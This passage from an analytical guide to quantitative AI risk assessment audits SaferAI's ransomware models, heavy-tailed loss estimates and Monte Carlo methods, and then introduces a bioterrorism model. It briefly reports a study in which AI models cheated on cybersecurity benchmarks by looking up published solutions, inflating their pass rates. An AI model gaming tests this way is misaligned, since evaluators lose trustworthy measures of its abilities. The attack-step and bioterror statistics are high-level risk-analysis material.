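All the SaferAI estimates assume that the attacker has full use of the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and block some users, so the analyst needs another term, *a*, for the probability that the attacker gets access to the dangerous capability. Murray and colleagues left it out because determined users could still get around the safeguards of leading models, and suggest adding it later as a multiplier. It should multiply only the part of the risk that depends on AI, since an attacker without access can still try the old way:

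P = a × P(success with AI) + (1 − a) × P(success without AI)

If a step succeeds 60% of the time with AI and 25% without it, and one attacker in five has access to the AI, the average chance of success is 32% (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 25%). Multiplying 60% by one fifth gives 12%, which is too low because it leaves out the attackers without access, who still succeed 25% of the time.

Access is also a common cause, because an attacker who has it at one step will usually have it at every step. The analyst should therefore apply the formula to the whole chain. For six independent steps like this one, that gives a success rate of 0.95%. Applying the formula to each step separately and multiplying the results gives 0.11%, which understates the rate by a factor of about nine. For a model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards, *a* is close to 1.

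The baseline figures reflect the defences of recent years, but the models also don't allow for companies responding to AI-assisted attacks, for example by using AI to find their own flaws first. Murray and colleagues justify this omission by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true when the defender is a small company with no security staff, but it is less likely when the defender is a bank.

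Tests of the models themselves often leave out the defender as well. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help and by routes that nobody had planted. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. But no security team was watching the network, the model's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave it a head start. An analyst who used this result to estimate a step's chance of success at 100% would ignore both the safeguards and the defenders.

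Some steps have no suitable benchmark. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether a model can talk an employee into revealing a password, yet the researchers used them for every step and relied on the experts to extrapolate. Estimates of how much AI helps an attacker deceive people are then based on how well it solves technical problems. The analyst should mark such estimates as weaker than the rest, or look for a trial that tests persuasion directly.

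### When models reach the top of the scale

The December study gave results for the best AI of 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. It also gave results for a hypothetical "saturated" model that could solve even the hardest tasks chosen from each benchmark.

Models have already reached that level on Cybench. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6, already an older model, passed nearly 100% of the tasks. Kouremetis also reports that cheating can inflate such scores. When 22 leading models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks, 37% of their passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. A real victim's network has no published solution, so an analyst should use scores that exclude cheating.

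The evidence for BountyBench is indirect. Breaking into Zero Energy without a planted route takes much the same skill as finding and exploiting real flaws, so today's best models would probably score far above 12.5%. This doesn't show that they can solve the hardest tasks nine times in ten. If a model's true success rate on Zero Energy were exactly 90%, it would still succeed in 12 out of 12 runs 28% of the time. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take 29 successes in a row.

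The experts were asked in advance about a hypothetical model that solves the whole benchmark, so their answers can now serve as estimates for the present. But the curve ends at that level, and every model that reaches it gets the same probability, however much better it is than the others. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy in every attempt, while the two Astra models solved it every time. All three can probably solve all of Cybench, in which case a curve based on Cybench gives them the same probability. That probability is then a minimum for the better models, provided the experts' curve was right up to that point.

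Murray and colleagues require benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum, so Cybench no longer qualifies. Replacing it means finding harder tasks and consulting the experts again, who may need a month of part-time work for one scenario. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, that test-makers are also struggling to keep up. One candidate is BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, a set of 100 private web-security exercises, of which the leading model had solved 22 by late November. Neither Astra model is among its top five, so the benchmark may have less room left than that score suggests. It also covers only websites and the interfaces between programs, which would leave most of the ransomware chain unmeasured.

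Saturation does give researchers a prediction to check. Murray and colleagues expected that once AI models mastered BountyBench, each ransomware gang would carry out enough additional double-extortion attacks for security firms to see the rise in their data. If no such rise appears, the experts may have overestimated what the benchmark implies. Alternatively, safeguards may have kept the gangs from using the AI models, or defenders may have kept pace. The risk model has no terms for either, so researchers can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

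## Step 5: Estimate how much harm follows

The earlier steps estimate how many loss events happen per year. The analyst now needs to estimate the loss magnitude, which is the harm from each event. For common crimes, most of the work is finding data. Catastrophes are harder to estimate because a few enormous events can account for nearly all the harm, and the usual way of entering a range into a model leaves those events out.

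### Money, deaths or a probability

If harm is measured in money, an analyst can add the cost of lost working days to that of ruined equipment and compare the total with the price of a safeguard. For an epidemic, deaths are a more natural unit. In either unit, the analyst can report an average per year or the probability of exceeding a stated amount, such as a 1% chance of more than 10,000 deaths in a year. Murray and colleagues report the expected loss in dollars per year, but note that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss.

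Converting deaths into money works tolerably well for small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. But at that rate, the deaths of all 8 billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, which nobody could pay because it is roughly 700 times what the world produces in a year.

An analyst could count lost output instead. World output is about $115 trillion a year, and with a discount rate of 5% all future output is worth $2,300 trillion. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction then counts as a loss of $2.3 billion a year, compared with $80 billion under the other method. This method also gives almost no weight to the death of a retired person. Neither figure includes people who would never be born, and a dollar figure does not show the ethical dispute over whether to count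 them.

It is safer to keep deaths and financial losses in separate columns and to report extinction as a probability without a monetary value. If officials need a single total, the analyst should state the conversion rate and show how a different rate would change the total.

### Losses without a boundary

A company counts only the losses that appear in its own accounts, both primary losses and the secondary losses caused by other people's reactions. An analyst estimating harm to society has to revisit both lists, because some of the company's losses are gains for others. For example, a customer who leaves goes to a rival, and a fine goes to the treasury. The analyst also has to include losses to society that don't appear in the company's accounts.

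The reactions also provoke further reactions. After an attack on a payment network, shops close, their suppliers go unpaid, and some of the suppliers' staff lose their jobs. If each dollar of loss causes *r* dollars of further loss in the next round, and *r* is below 1, then

total loss = direct loss × (1 + r + r² + …) = direct loss / (1 − r)

Suppose the direct loss is $10 billion. The total is $20 billion if *r* is 0.5 and $50 billion if *r* is 0.8. An analyst who stops after one round of reactions gets $15 billion and $18 billion, which are much closer together. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Since nobody knows *r* for an AI catastrophe, the analyst has to limit which losses count, for example to all losses to anyone within two years, and use the same limit with and without AI.

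Even data breaches, which are far better documented, raise these problems. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) note in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* that criminals can multiply the damage by combining records from several breaches, and that the full social cost is hard to estimate.

The cost per record also depends on the size of the breach. Wheatley and colleagues cite an average of $148 per record for breaches of up to 100,000 records, but $1 to $5 for those above 50 million. A breach of 3 billion records would cost $444 billion at the first rate, but only $3 billion to $15 billion at the second. In a disaster that fills the hospitals, the harm per victim would probably rise with the number of victims.

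### The range that leaves out the catastrophe

Analysts often turn an expert's lowest value *a*, most likely value *m* and highest value *b* into a PERT distribution, a smooth hump that starts at *a*, peaks at *m* and ends at *b*. Its mean is the formula from Step 4:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose an attack costs at least $100,000, most often $1 million, and at most $20 million. The mean of the PERT distribution is then (0.1 + 4 + 20) / 6, or about $4 million. Now suppose that one attack in 1,000 spreads through a software supplier and costs $50 billion. Such attacks add $50 million to the average cost per attack, more than twelve times the PERT mean, but a simulation that draws from the PERT distribution will never produce one because the distribution's maximum is $20 million.

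Raising *b* to $50 billion doesn't solve the problem. The mean becomes about $8.3 billion, far above the true average of $54 million, because the formula gives the highest value a weight of one sixth no matter how unlikely it is.

Murray and colleagues use PERT distributions for damage per attack. They chose distributions with limits to rule out impossible values. For costs, they mention the log-normal, which has no upper limit, as an alternative. In their model, the limits apply to the *average* damage, so the expert is supposed to allow for rare disasters when estimating it. In the example, the expert would have to give an average of $54 million even though 999 attacks in 1,000 cost about $4 million.

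Murray and colleagues concede that harm is hard to estimate by intuition. They think damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the expected harm. They conclude that they probably underestimated the total risk, and recommend modelling the tail separately.

The problem may be worse in the eight scenarios that rely on simulated experts. In the one scenario that both panels judged, the human experts' estimates of total risk became more heavy-tailed as AI capability rose, while the simulated experts' estimates showed no clear pattern.

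### How much the exponent matters

The Pareto distribution is a common model for heavy tails and has no upper limit. If the smallest loss is 1, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

P(loss > x) = 1 / x^α

The exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. The median is 2^(1/α). The mean is α / (α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

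| Exponent α | Median loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 1.88 | 11 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | Infinite |
| 0.7 | 2.69 | Infinite |

Lowering the exponent from 1.5 to 1.1 raises the mean from 3 to 11 but the median by only about 18%, so someone who sees mostly typical incidents might not notice the change.

At an exponent of 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. Each tenfold range of losses, such as 1 to 10, 10 to 100, or 100 to 1,000, then adds the same amount to the mean, so the mean is infinite. In practice, the average of the recorded losses keeps jumping upward as new records arrive.

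Real losses are finite because the amount of money in the world is limited. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) accept this but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better. Any set of recorded losses has a finite average, even if the underlying mean is infinite.

Ordinary incidents provide little information about the exponent. When α is 1.1, only one loss in 100 exceeds 66, but those losses account for two thirds of the mean. A sample of 100 incidents will contain about one of them, and often none. Estimates of the exponent therefore use only the largest losses, roughly the top 1% to 5% according to Chen and Wang, which is at most ten losses from 200 incidents. The standard error is about α divided by the square root of the number of losses used. An estimate of 1.2 from ten losses therefore has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.9, so the mean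 could be anywhere from about 2 to infinity.

More data on small incidents would help estimate large losses only if large losses arose in the same way as small ones. An attack that spreads through a shared supplier may follow a different pattern from one that stops at a single company.

### What the records of cyber losses show

The dispute over cyber tails began with data breaches, which researchers can measure by the number of personal records stolen. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found a tail exponent of about 0.7, which implies an infinite mean. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records and found that the exponent had fallen from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. It also detected a maximum breach size of about 200 million records,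 which kept the mean finite, and projected that this maximum would grow by half within five years.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, disagreed. They modelled 2,253 American breaches from a public database and found no growth in size or frequency over ten years. A log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed but always has a finite mean, fitted the sizes best, although the largest breaches deviated from the fitted line. They argued that the power law in the earlier work could not be told apart from the tail of a log-normal. They also thought the alarming yearly increases in industry reports could be due to chance, because totals vary so much in heavy-tailed data.

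Then a breach of 3 billion records came to light, 15 times the maximum that Wheatley and colleagues had estimated. Edwards and colleagues had forecast a 25.7% chance of a breach of at least 80 million records within three years, which was reasonable, but their fitted parameters imply only about a 0.3% chance of one as large as 3 billion. This comparison is approximate because the datasets don't count exactly the same records.

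In their 2019 paper, Wheatley and colleagues re-examined hacking breaches and found exponents of 0.3 to 0.4 for recent years. But the largest breaches were rarer than a pure Pareto tail predicts. A Pareto with an upper limit and a log-normal both fitted well, and they could not tell from the data which was better. The original claim of an unlimited power law therefore looks too strong, although the tail is still extremely heavy.

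The distribution of costs also has a different tail from the distribution of records. If cost grows as the number of records to the power *k*, the tail exponent for cost is α / *k*, ignoring other variation in cost. The 2019 paper cites two estimates of *k*, 0.76 and 0.3. With α at 0.37, the first gives an exponent of about 0.5, so the mean cost is infinite, and the second gives about 1.2, so the mean is finite.

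Direct studies of financial losses disagree in much the same way:

- Chen and Wang cite exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. For banks' operational losses, such as fraud and system failures, they cite 0.7 to 1.2 across eight business lines. Six of the eight were below 1, but only two significantly so.
- *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports tails consistent with an infinite mean for some kinds of cyber loss, with wide variation in the estimates.
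- *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) fits a log-normal with a median loss of $108,000 and a mean of $16.8 million. The mean is higher than 90% of losses.
- *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) gives a tail index of 0.81 for cyber complaints, most of them about fraud. The index there is the inverse of α, so the exponent is about 1.24 and the mean is finite.

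The newest estimate comes from insurance. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, compared 24 cyber catastrophes of at least $1 billion over 30 years with smaller events from insurance claims, using the number of victims as a stand-in for the loss. They found a power law plausible, with an exponent of 0.70 to 0.85, which means each tenfold rise in size makes an event five to seven times rarer. They extrapolate that an event costing $100 billion to $250 billion should occur about once in 206 years, which they call "catastrophic, but not extraordinary" by the standards of other insurance.

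If the same line continued, an event ten times larger would occur about once in 1,000 to 1,400 years and add 1.4 to 2 times as much to the average annual loss as the smaller event does. Thirty years of records can't show whether the line continues that far.

An exponent from about 0.6 to 1.3 seems defensible for cyber losses, so the mean may or may not be finite. AI could also change the exponent. If a model helps one attacker exploit the same flaw at thousands of companies at once, the largest losses could grow while the typical loss hardly changes. Counting deaths instead of dollars doesn't avoid the problem, since Chen and Wang also cite exponents below 1 for deaths in major earthquakes and pandemics.

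### Putting the tail back

The simplest remedy is to give the catastrophe its own row in the table of scenarios, with its own frequency and loss. Suppose the attack in the PERT example succeeds 100 times a year:

| Scenario | Events a year | Average loss | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack stays within one company | 99.9 | $4 million | $400 million |
| Attack spreads through a supplier | 0.1 | $50 billion | $5 billion |

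Most of the risk depends on the 0.1, so that number needs the most evidence. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) similarly calibrates stress scenarios for insurers, because there may be too little past data on systemic cyber events to estimate the rare, extreme losses.

An analyst can also replace the average with the curve that Kaplan and Garrick preferred, which shows the chance of exceeding each level of loss. This exceedance curve exists even when the average is infinite. Insurers often look at particular points on it, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes two common benchmarks, the losses that insurers expect once in 100 years and once in 250 years.

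Suppose there are 20 independent loss events a year on average, each costing at least $1 million, with a Pareto tail. The chance of at least one loss above *x* million dollars is 1 − e^(−20 / x^α):

| At least one loss in a year above | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 47% | 80% | 98% |
| $100 million | 2% | 12% | 55% |
| $1 billion | 0.06% | 1% | 15% |

The curve makes the uncertainty easier to see but doesn't remove it. The largest single loss expected once in 250 years is about $290 million with the first exponent, $2.3 billion with the second and $190 billion with the third. An analyst who can't choose between the exponents should publish all three curves.

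If a decision requires an average, the analyst can cap the loss and state the cap. With an exponent of 0.7 and a minimum loss of $1 million, counting every loss above $1 billion as $1 billion gives a mean of $24 million. Raising the cap to $1 trillion increases the mean to $208 million. With an exponent of 1.1, the same change raises the mean only from $6 million to $8.5 million. Chen and Wang warn that caps can give "varying or even misleading results", so the analyst should show the results for several caps.

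The cap should be based on the total that could be lost, such as the number of machines that run the same software, because the largest loss so far can be a poor guide, as the breach of 3 billion records showed. For deaths, the cap is the world's population. Extinction still needs a separate row, because we can't tell from a curve fitted to smaller disasters whether anything would stop the largest ones short of killing everyone.

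## Step 6: Run the calculation, with a ransomware model worked through

After estimating the number of attempts, the chance of success and the loss, an analyst multiplies them to get the total. Carrying the uncertainty in each estimate through to that total is harder. Murray and colleagues published every input to their baseline model of ransomware against small companies, so anyone can redo the calculation and check where the numbers came from.

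The model covers gangs of about ten people with roughly $1 million to spend. These gangs are affiliates, meaning that they use an operator's ransomware and give the operator about 20% of each ransom. They attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The inputs describe a world in which AI gives the gangs no real help:

| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
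| Break in through a software flaw | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Find the important systems and data | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gather files | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Stay in contact with the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copy the files out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the company's systems | 60% | 80% | 90% |
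| Average ransom per success | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The low and high values are 5th and 95th percentiles, so the researchers give each true value a 90% chance of lying between them. With the most likely values, the chance that all nine steps succeed is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 6.4%

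The rest of the calculation is short:

Successes = 10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 = 128 a year

Loss per success = $165,000 + $650,000 = $815,000

Risk = 128 × $815,000 = $104 million a year

(Murray and colleagues round the loss to $0.8 million and report $102 million.) The $165,000 already allows for victims who refuse to pay, because it is the average payment of $550,000 multiplied by the roughly 30% of victims who pay. An analyst who also added a 30% payment step to the chain would count the refusals twice. Recovery makes up four fifths of the loss, so the total is much more sensitive to the recovery cost than to the ransom.

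### From ranges to a distribution

Monte Carlo simulation turns the ranges into a distribution of possible totals:

1. Fit a probability distribution to the low, most likely and high values of each input.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Multiply the drawn values to get one possible total.
4. Repeat this many thousands of times and sort the totals.

One draw might have 17 groups, 140 attempts each, a 9% chance of success and a loss of $1.1 million per success, which gives $236 million a year. The next might have 4 groups, 260 attempts each, a 3% chance and a loss of $700,000, which gives $22 million. The share of draws above any amount is the estimated probability that the risk exceeds that amount.

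The $104 million is not the mean of this distribution, because several inputs could be far above their most likely values but only a little below them. The number of groups, for example, could be 30 above its most likely value but only 9 below it, so its average is higher than 10. If the inputs are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means. The PERT formula from Step 5 gives a rough figure for each mean:

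Groups = (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5

Attempts = (75 + 4 × 200 + 500) / 6 = 229

The same formula gives a 5.7% chance of success and a loss of $918,000, so

Mean risk = 13.5 × 229 × 0.057 × $918,000 = $162 million a year

That is over 50% more than the product of the most likely values. It is probably still too low, because this shortcut treats the low and high values as limits, when the true value has a 10% chance of lying outside them.

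Multiplying the most likely values doesn't give the most likely result. In the simulation of attackers using 2025 AI, the most likely values for the nine steps multiply to 11%, but the most common value for the whole attack was 1.6%. (If the 1.6% also includes the chance that the victim pays, it should be compared with 3.7% instead.) With nine uncertain steps, a few will usually fall well below their most likely values, and each of those lowers the product. Experts tend to give the most likely value when asked for a best guess, which is why Murray and colleagues fit distributions to the answers before combining them.

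The same simulation, which used estimates from simulated experts, gave a 90% range for the total of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year. The most common total was about $103 million. This is the peak of a simulated distribution, while the baseline of $102 million is a product of best guesses, so the similar figures are not evidence that AI made no difference. To measure AI's effect, an analyst should compare the means of two simulations.

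The range describes uncertainty about the *average* yearly loss. Its upper end means that the average has a 5% chance of being above $1.75 billion, not that losses will exceed that amount one year in twenty. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post by the SaferAI researchers, says the method should support claims such as "X% probability of >$Y in annual damages". To make such a claim about a particular year, the analyst has to add two more draws, the number of successful attacks in that year and the loss from each. These draws change little when a model expects 128 independent successes a year, since the count will usually be within about 11 of that, but they change the result a great deal when the model expects one success in 50 years.

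### Checking the number of attempts

The records cover mostly successful attacks, as noted in Step 3, so an analyst can estimate the number of successes (attempts multiplied by the success rate) much better than either the number of attempts or the success rate alone. For example, 128 successes are equally consistent with 2,000 attempts at a 6.4% success rate and 12,800 attempts at a 1% success rate.

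Today's losses are the same in both cases, but the forecasts differ. If the gangs don't make more attempts, better AI could multiply the number of successes by at most 16 if 6.4% of attempts succeed now, and by at most 100 if 1% do.

Murray and colleagues estimated the attempts per group in three ways:

- **Labour: 150 a year.** An attempt takes about five person-days on average, and six of the ten members work on attacks, which allows six attempts a week. The researchers halved this because six seemed too many for such a small group to manage.
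- **Past incidents: 350 a year.** Each person has three or four successes a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and the group has ten people.
- **Motivation: 400 a year.** The group needs about one paid ransom a month to keep going, one attempt in ten succeeds, and 30% of victims pay.

They chose 200, giving the most weight to the labour estimate. But the other two estimates, 350 and 400, assume a 10% success rate, and the finished model's rate is 6.4%. At that rate, they become about 550 and 625. The choice of 200 may still be right, because the labour estimate does not use the 10% rate. But the three estimates now differ by a factor of four, and the model's range of 75 to 500 is too narrow to cover them.

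### Per person or per group?

At 200 attempts and 6.4%, each group has 12.8 successes a year. The incident counts that Murray and colleagues cite look much lower:

- LockBit, the most active ransomware operation of 2022, had more than 2,500 victims in four years and about 190 affiliates, or roughly 3 victims per affiliate per year.
- RansomHub claimed 88 attacks in February 2025. If it had as many affiliates as LockBit, that is about 6 per affiliate per year.
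- After police disrupted LockBit, its 75 remaining affiliates carried out about 110 attacks in four months, or 4 to 5 per affiliate per year.
- Two men convicted as LockBit affiliates had each carried out at least 12 attacks, one over two years and the other over three, which gives 4 to 6 a year.

Only the last of these counts people. The others count affiliates, and elsewhere in the model an affiliate is the whole group. But the estimate of 350 attempts takes three or four successes as one person's yearly total and multiplies by ten.

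A third reading, between these two, is that successes rise in proportion to the number of members. The researchers' figures are about 700 affiliates and 3,000 members, or a little over four members per affiliate, so a group of ten would have more than twice as many successes as the average affiliate.

| If the counts of 3 to 6 a year are | Successes per ten-person group | Total harm a year |
|---|---|---|
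| Per group of ten | 3–6 | $24–49 million |
| Per affiliate of average size | 7–14 | $57–114 million |
| Per person | 30–60 | $245–489 million |

The model's figure of 12.8 fits the middle reading of the counts. It is at least twice the counts if they are per group, and less than half of what they imply if they are per person.

Ransom payments provide another check. In the model, the ten groups collect about $21 million a year and contain 100 of the 3,000 people. If everyone earned the same, all 3,000 would collect about $600 million, which is reasonably close to the $813 million that the research firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. The per-person reading would give $1.5 billion to $3 billion, which seems too high for that reading to be right.

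But this check depends on the average ransom, which may be too high. LockBit collected $91 million from about 1,700 attacks in the United States. That is about $53,000 per attack, a third of the model's figure. With that average, the per-person reading gives $480 million to $950 million, which fits the Chainalysis total. Payment data can therefore check only the product of the number of successes and the average ransom, not each number separately. Finding out how many people make up a typical affiliate would probably improve this model more than another round of expert estimates.

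### Checking the number of groups

Murray and colleagues narrowed a larger count down to 10 groups. They estimated that there were about 80 ransomware operators, but counted affiliates for only eight, which had 700 in total. They assumed that 200 of these affiliates were ten-person groups. They then kept the 40% that attack companies of this size, the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt files, and the 29% of the remainder that break in through a software flaw. This leaves about nine, which they rounded to 10. If each of the 72 operators they left out had just five affiliates, the number of groups and the total harm would both rise by half.

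The 29% is a share of attacks, not of gangs. A typical gang may use software flaws for some attacks and stolen passwords for others. If so, all 32 gangs make attempts of this kind, but each makes 29% as many. The total is the same, but an analyst who wants to know whether AI adds new gangs or makes existing ones busier would start with the wrong number of gangs and the wrong number of attempts per gang.

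The range of 1 to 40 comes from setting most of these shares low together, then high together. If the shares are independent, they will rarely all be low or all be high, so the range is probably too wide for a given number of affiliates. But both ends start from 700, so the range doesn't account for the missing operators.

### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine models, attackers with 2025 AI caused more expected harm than attackers without it. The largest relative increase was in email fraud by amateurs. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's ability to write personalised messages and gather information about their recipients. There was no clear relationship between the attackers' skill and the size of the increase.

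Harm fell in the models of state espionage and ransomware against large companies. These two results are weak evidence that AI made anyone safer, because they come partly from the simulated experts' narrow ranges, described in Step 4.

The models also gave little support to the idea that AI lets gangs move on to bigger victims. With better AI, more gangs attacked small companies, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. For infrastructure, the number of attackers grew more for large sites, but the number of successful attacks grew more for small ones.

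For ransomware against small companies, the human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Most of the gap must come from the quantities, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. If the simulated estimates of both the number of gangs and the attempts per gang were 70% lower, their product would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the human figure, a difference of about a factor of eleven.

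*Scalable Delphi* (2026) is more hopeful about using language models this way, partly because the models have given well-calibrated probabilities in forecasting tests. But those tests used questions with known answers, and nobody knows how many new gangs a better model would create. Trials with people could replace some of these estimates. For RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), the British AI Security Institute commissioned a trial of how access to AI affects hacking by people below expert level.

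Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help with relative and directional questions, such as which risks to address first. That seems reasonable for large differences within one model. Comparisons between models are riskier, because the two falls show that the width of a simulated expert's range can change even the direction of a result. The nine totals also don't add up to the total harm from cybercrime, because the researchers narrowed each scenario to make it easier to estimate.

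### Dividing the increase among its causes

According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one of the main purposes of these models is to show where the risk comes from. Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the factors that produced it. The method changes the factors one at a time from their baseline values to their values with AI, repeats this in every possible order, and averages what each factor adds to the risk.

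In a model that only multiplies, the calculation becomes simple if the analyst works with logarithms. Each factor's share is then

share = log(factor with AI / factor without AI) / sum of the absolute values of these logs

Suppose AI quadruples the number of gangs and doubles their chance of success, while everything else stays the same. The risk rises eightfold, which is three doublings. Two of them come from the number of gangs, so we attribute two thirds of the increase to it and one third to the chance of success.

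None of the four factors (number of actors, attempts per actor, chance of success and damage per attack) dominated across the nine models. A factor that drove the increase in one model sometimes fell in another. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest driver, because the simulated experts thought more attacks would raise the risk of arrest and require more infrastructure. Among the steps of an attack, AI helped most with breaking in, running malicious code and causing the final damage, though this also varied a lot between models.

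These shares add up to 100% whether the risk rose tenfold or by 2%, so an analyst should always report the total change as well. The shares are also affected by the problem with the simulated experts' ranges, which made some factors fall even in models where the total risk rose.

A defender deciding where to spend money should compare the cost of halving each factor, because halving any one of them halves the total, even if AI has not changed that factor. The factor with the largest share is therefore not necessarily the best one to spend on. Comparing the factors this way assumes that they are independent, which the SaferAI researchers acknowledge is a limitation.

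### Grading the nine models

The five-question test from Step 1 separates the ordinary crimes from the attacks by states:

| | Loss event | Steps | Rate or probability | Measurement | Harm | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware (two models), email fraud, data theft with extortion, flooding a service with traffic | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Stealing passwords for resale | Survives in part | Survives in part | Survives | Survives | Survives in part | Survives in part |
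| Sabotage of infrastructure (two models) | Survives | Survives | Survives in part | Survives in part | Survives in part | Survives in part |
| State espionage | Survives in part | Survives in part | Survives in part | Survives in part | Survives in part | Survives in part |

The method works for ordinary crimes because they happen often, have countable victims and cause losses in dollars. Researchers can also test the steps, though email fraud needs a trial with people instead of the two benchmarks. But the published ransomware total could still be several times too high or too low, as the audit shows.

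Stealing passwords for resale is an ordinary crime too, but most of the harm comes later, when somebody buys the passwords and uses them. Murray and colleagues modelled the theft in detail and the later attack only roughly. They considered only buyers who use the passwords for ransomware, so an analyst who added this model to a general model of ransomware would count some attacks twice.

The sabotage models have a clear loss event, a power cut. In the larger model, a state's hackers hide in an American electricity company's network and wait for a signal. They then disconnect about 30 substations, cutting power to about a million customers. The researchers pieced together the attack from separate incidents, including a 2017 campaign against energy companies and malware used against Ukraine's grid in 2022.

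The difficulty is the rate. The state wants the *option* of cutting the power in a future crisis, so years may pass between the break-in and the loss event. The analyst needs two terms:

loss events per year = share of the time the state has working access × crises per year in which it would use it

Suppose, using invented figures, that the state has access half the time, that it would use that access once in 40 years, and that the power cut would cost $4 billion. The attack rate is then 0.5 × 0.025 = 1.25% a year, and the expected loss is $50 million a year. AI that gave the state permanent access would double the risk. How often the state would use its access depends on a political decision that no benchmark measures and that has few precedents. The same decision could trigger attacks on several electricity companies at once, so an analyst who treated those attacks as independent would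 underestimate losses in the worst year.

The model's methods for measurement apply only partly to AI catastrophe scenarios, because researchers can test AI on office networks more easily than on a working power grid, and they cannot run a trial with a state's best hackers. Its methods for estimating harm also apply only partly, because the dollar figures may leave out deaths.

The evidence on espionage is weaker than the evidence on ransomware for every part of the model. A company may never learn that somebody copied its missile designs, the methods of the most capable states are largely unknown, and how much a stolen design harms a country is hard to estimate.

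None of the nine models covers a worm, a program that spreads between computers without further help from the attacker. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models how AI could help attackers build data-damaging worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017. A worm has a recognisable loss event and steps that can fail, but there are few past cases to estimate a rate from, and one successful worm can hit thousands of companies. An analyst who wants a total for cybercrime should therefore give worms their own row, as in Step 5.

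## Biological attack threat models put to the test

No terrorist has yet started an epidemic with an engineered virus, so analysts can't model such an attack from incident reports, the way Murray and colleagues modelled ransomware. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) instead builds a model from degree statistics, records of other kinds of violence, the history of natural epidemics and expert judgement. The model covers only a person or very small group who makes a virus to cause an epidemic. States and better-funded groups would need separate models.

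### Righetti's six terms

The model multiplies six terms to get expected deaths per year:

| Term | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People | People with the relevant education and enough money | American degree and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world |
| Laboratory success | Share who could make the virus if nobody stopped them | Experts' judgement and estimates of how long people keep trying |
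| Operational success | Share of those who could also carry out the rest of the plan | Success rates of bomb plots, assassination attempts and heists |
| Willingness | Chance per year that such a person tries | Past cases and rates of other rare violence |
| Chance of an epidemic | Chance that an attack kills at least 10,000 people | Mostly private conversations with experts |
| Deaths per epidemic | Average deaths once an epidemic starts | Records of natural epidemics |

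Righetti estimates the first four terms separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. The AI scenario includes no safeguards. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates in a trial to make a virus within three months, and that a panel of security specialists rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory.

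| Without AI → with AI | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Willingness per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks a year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

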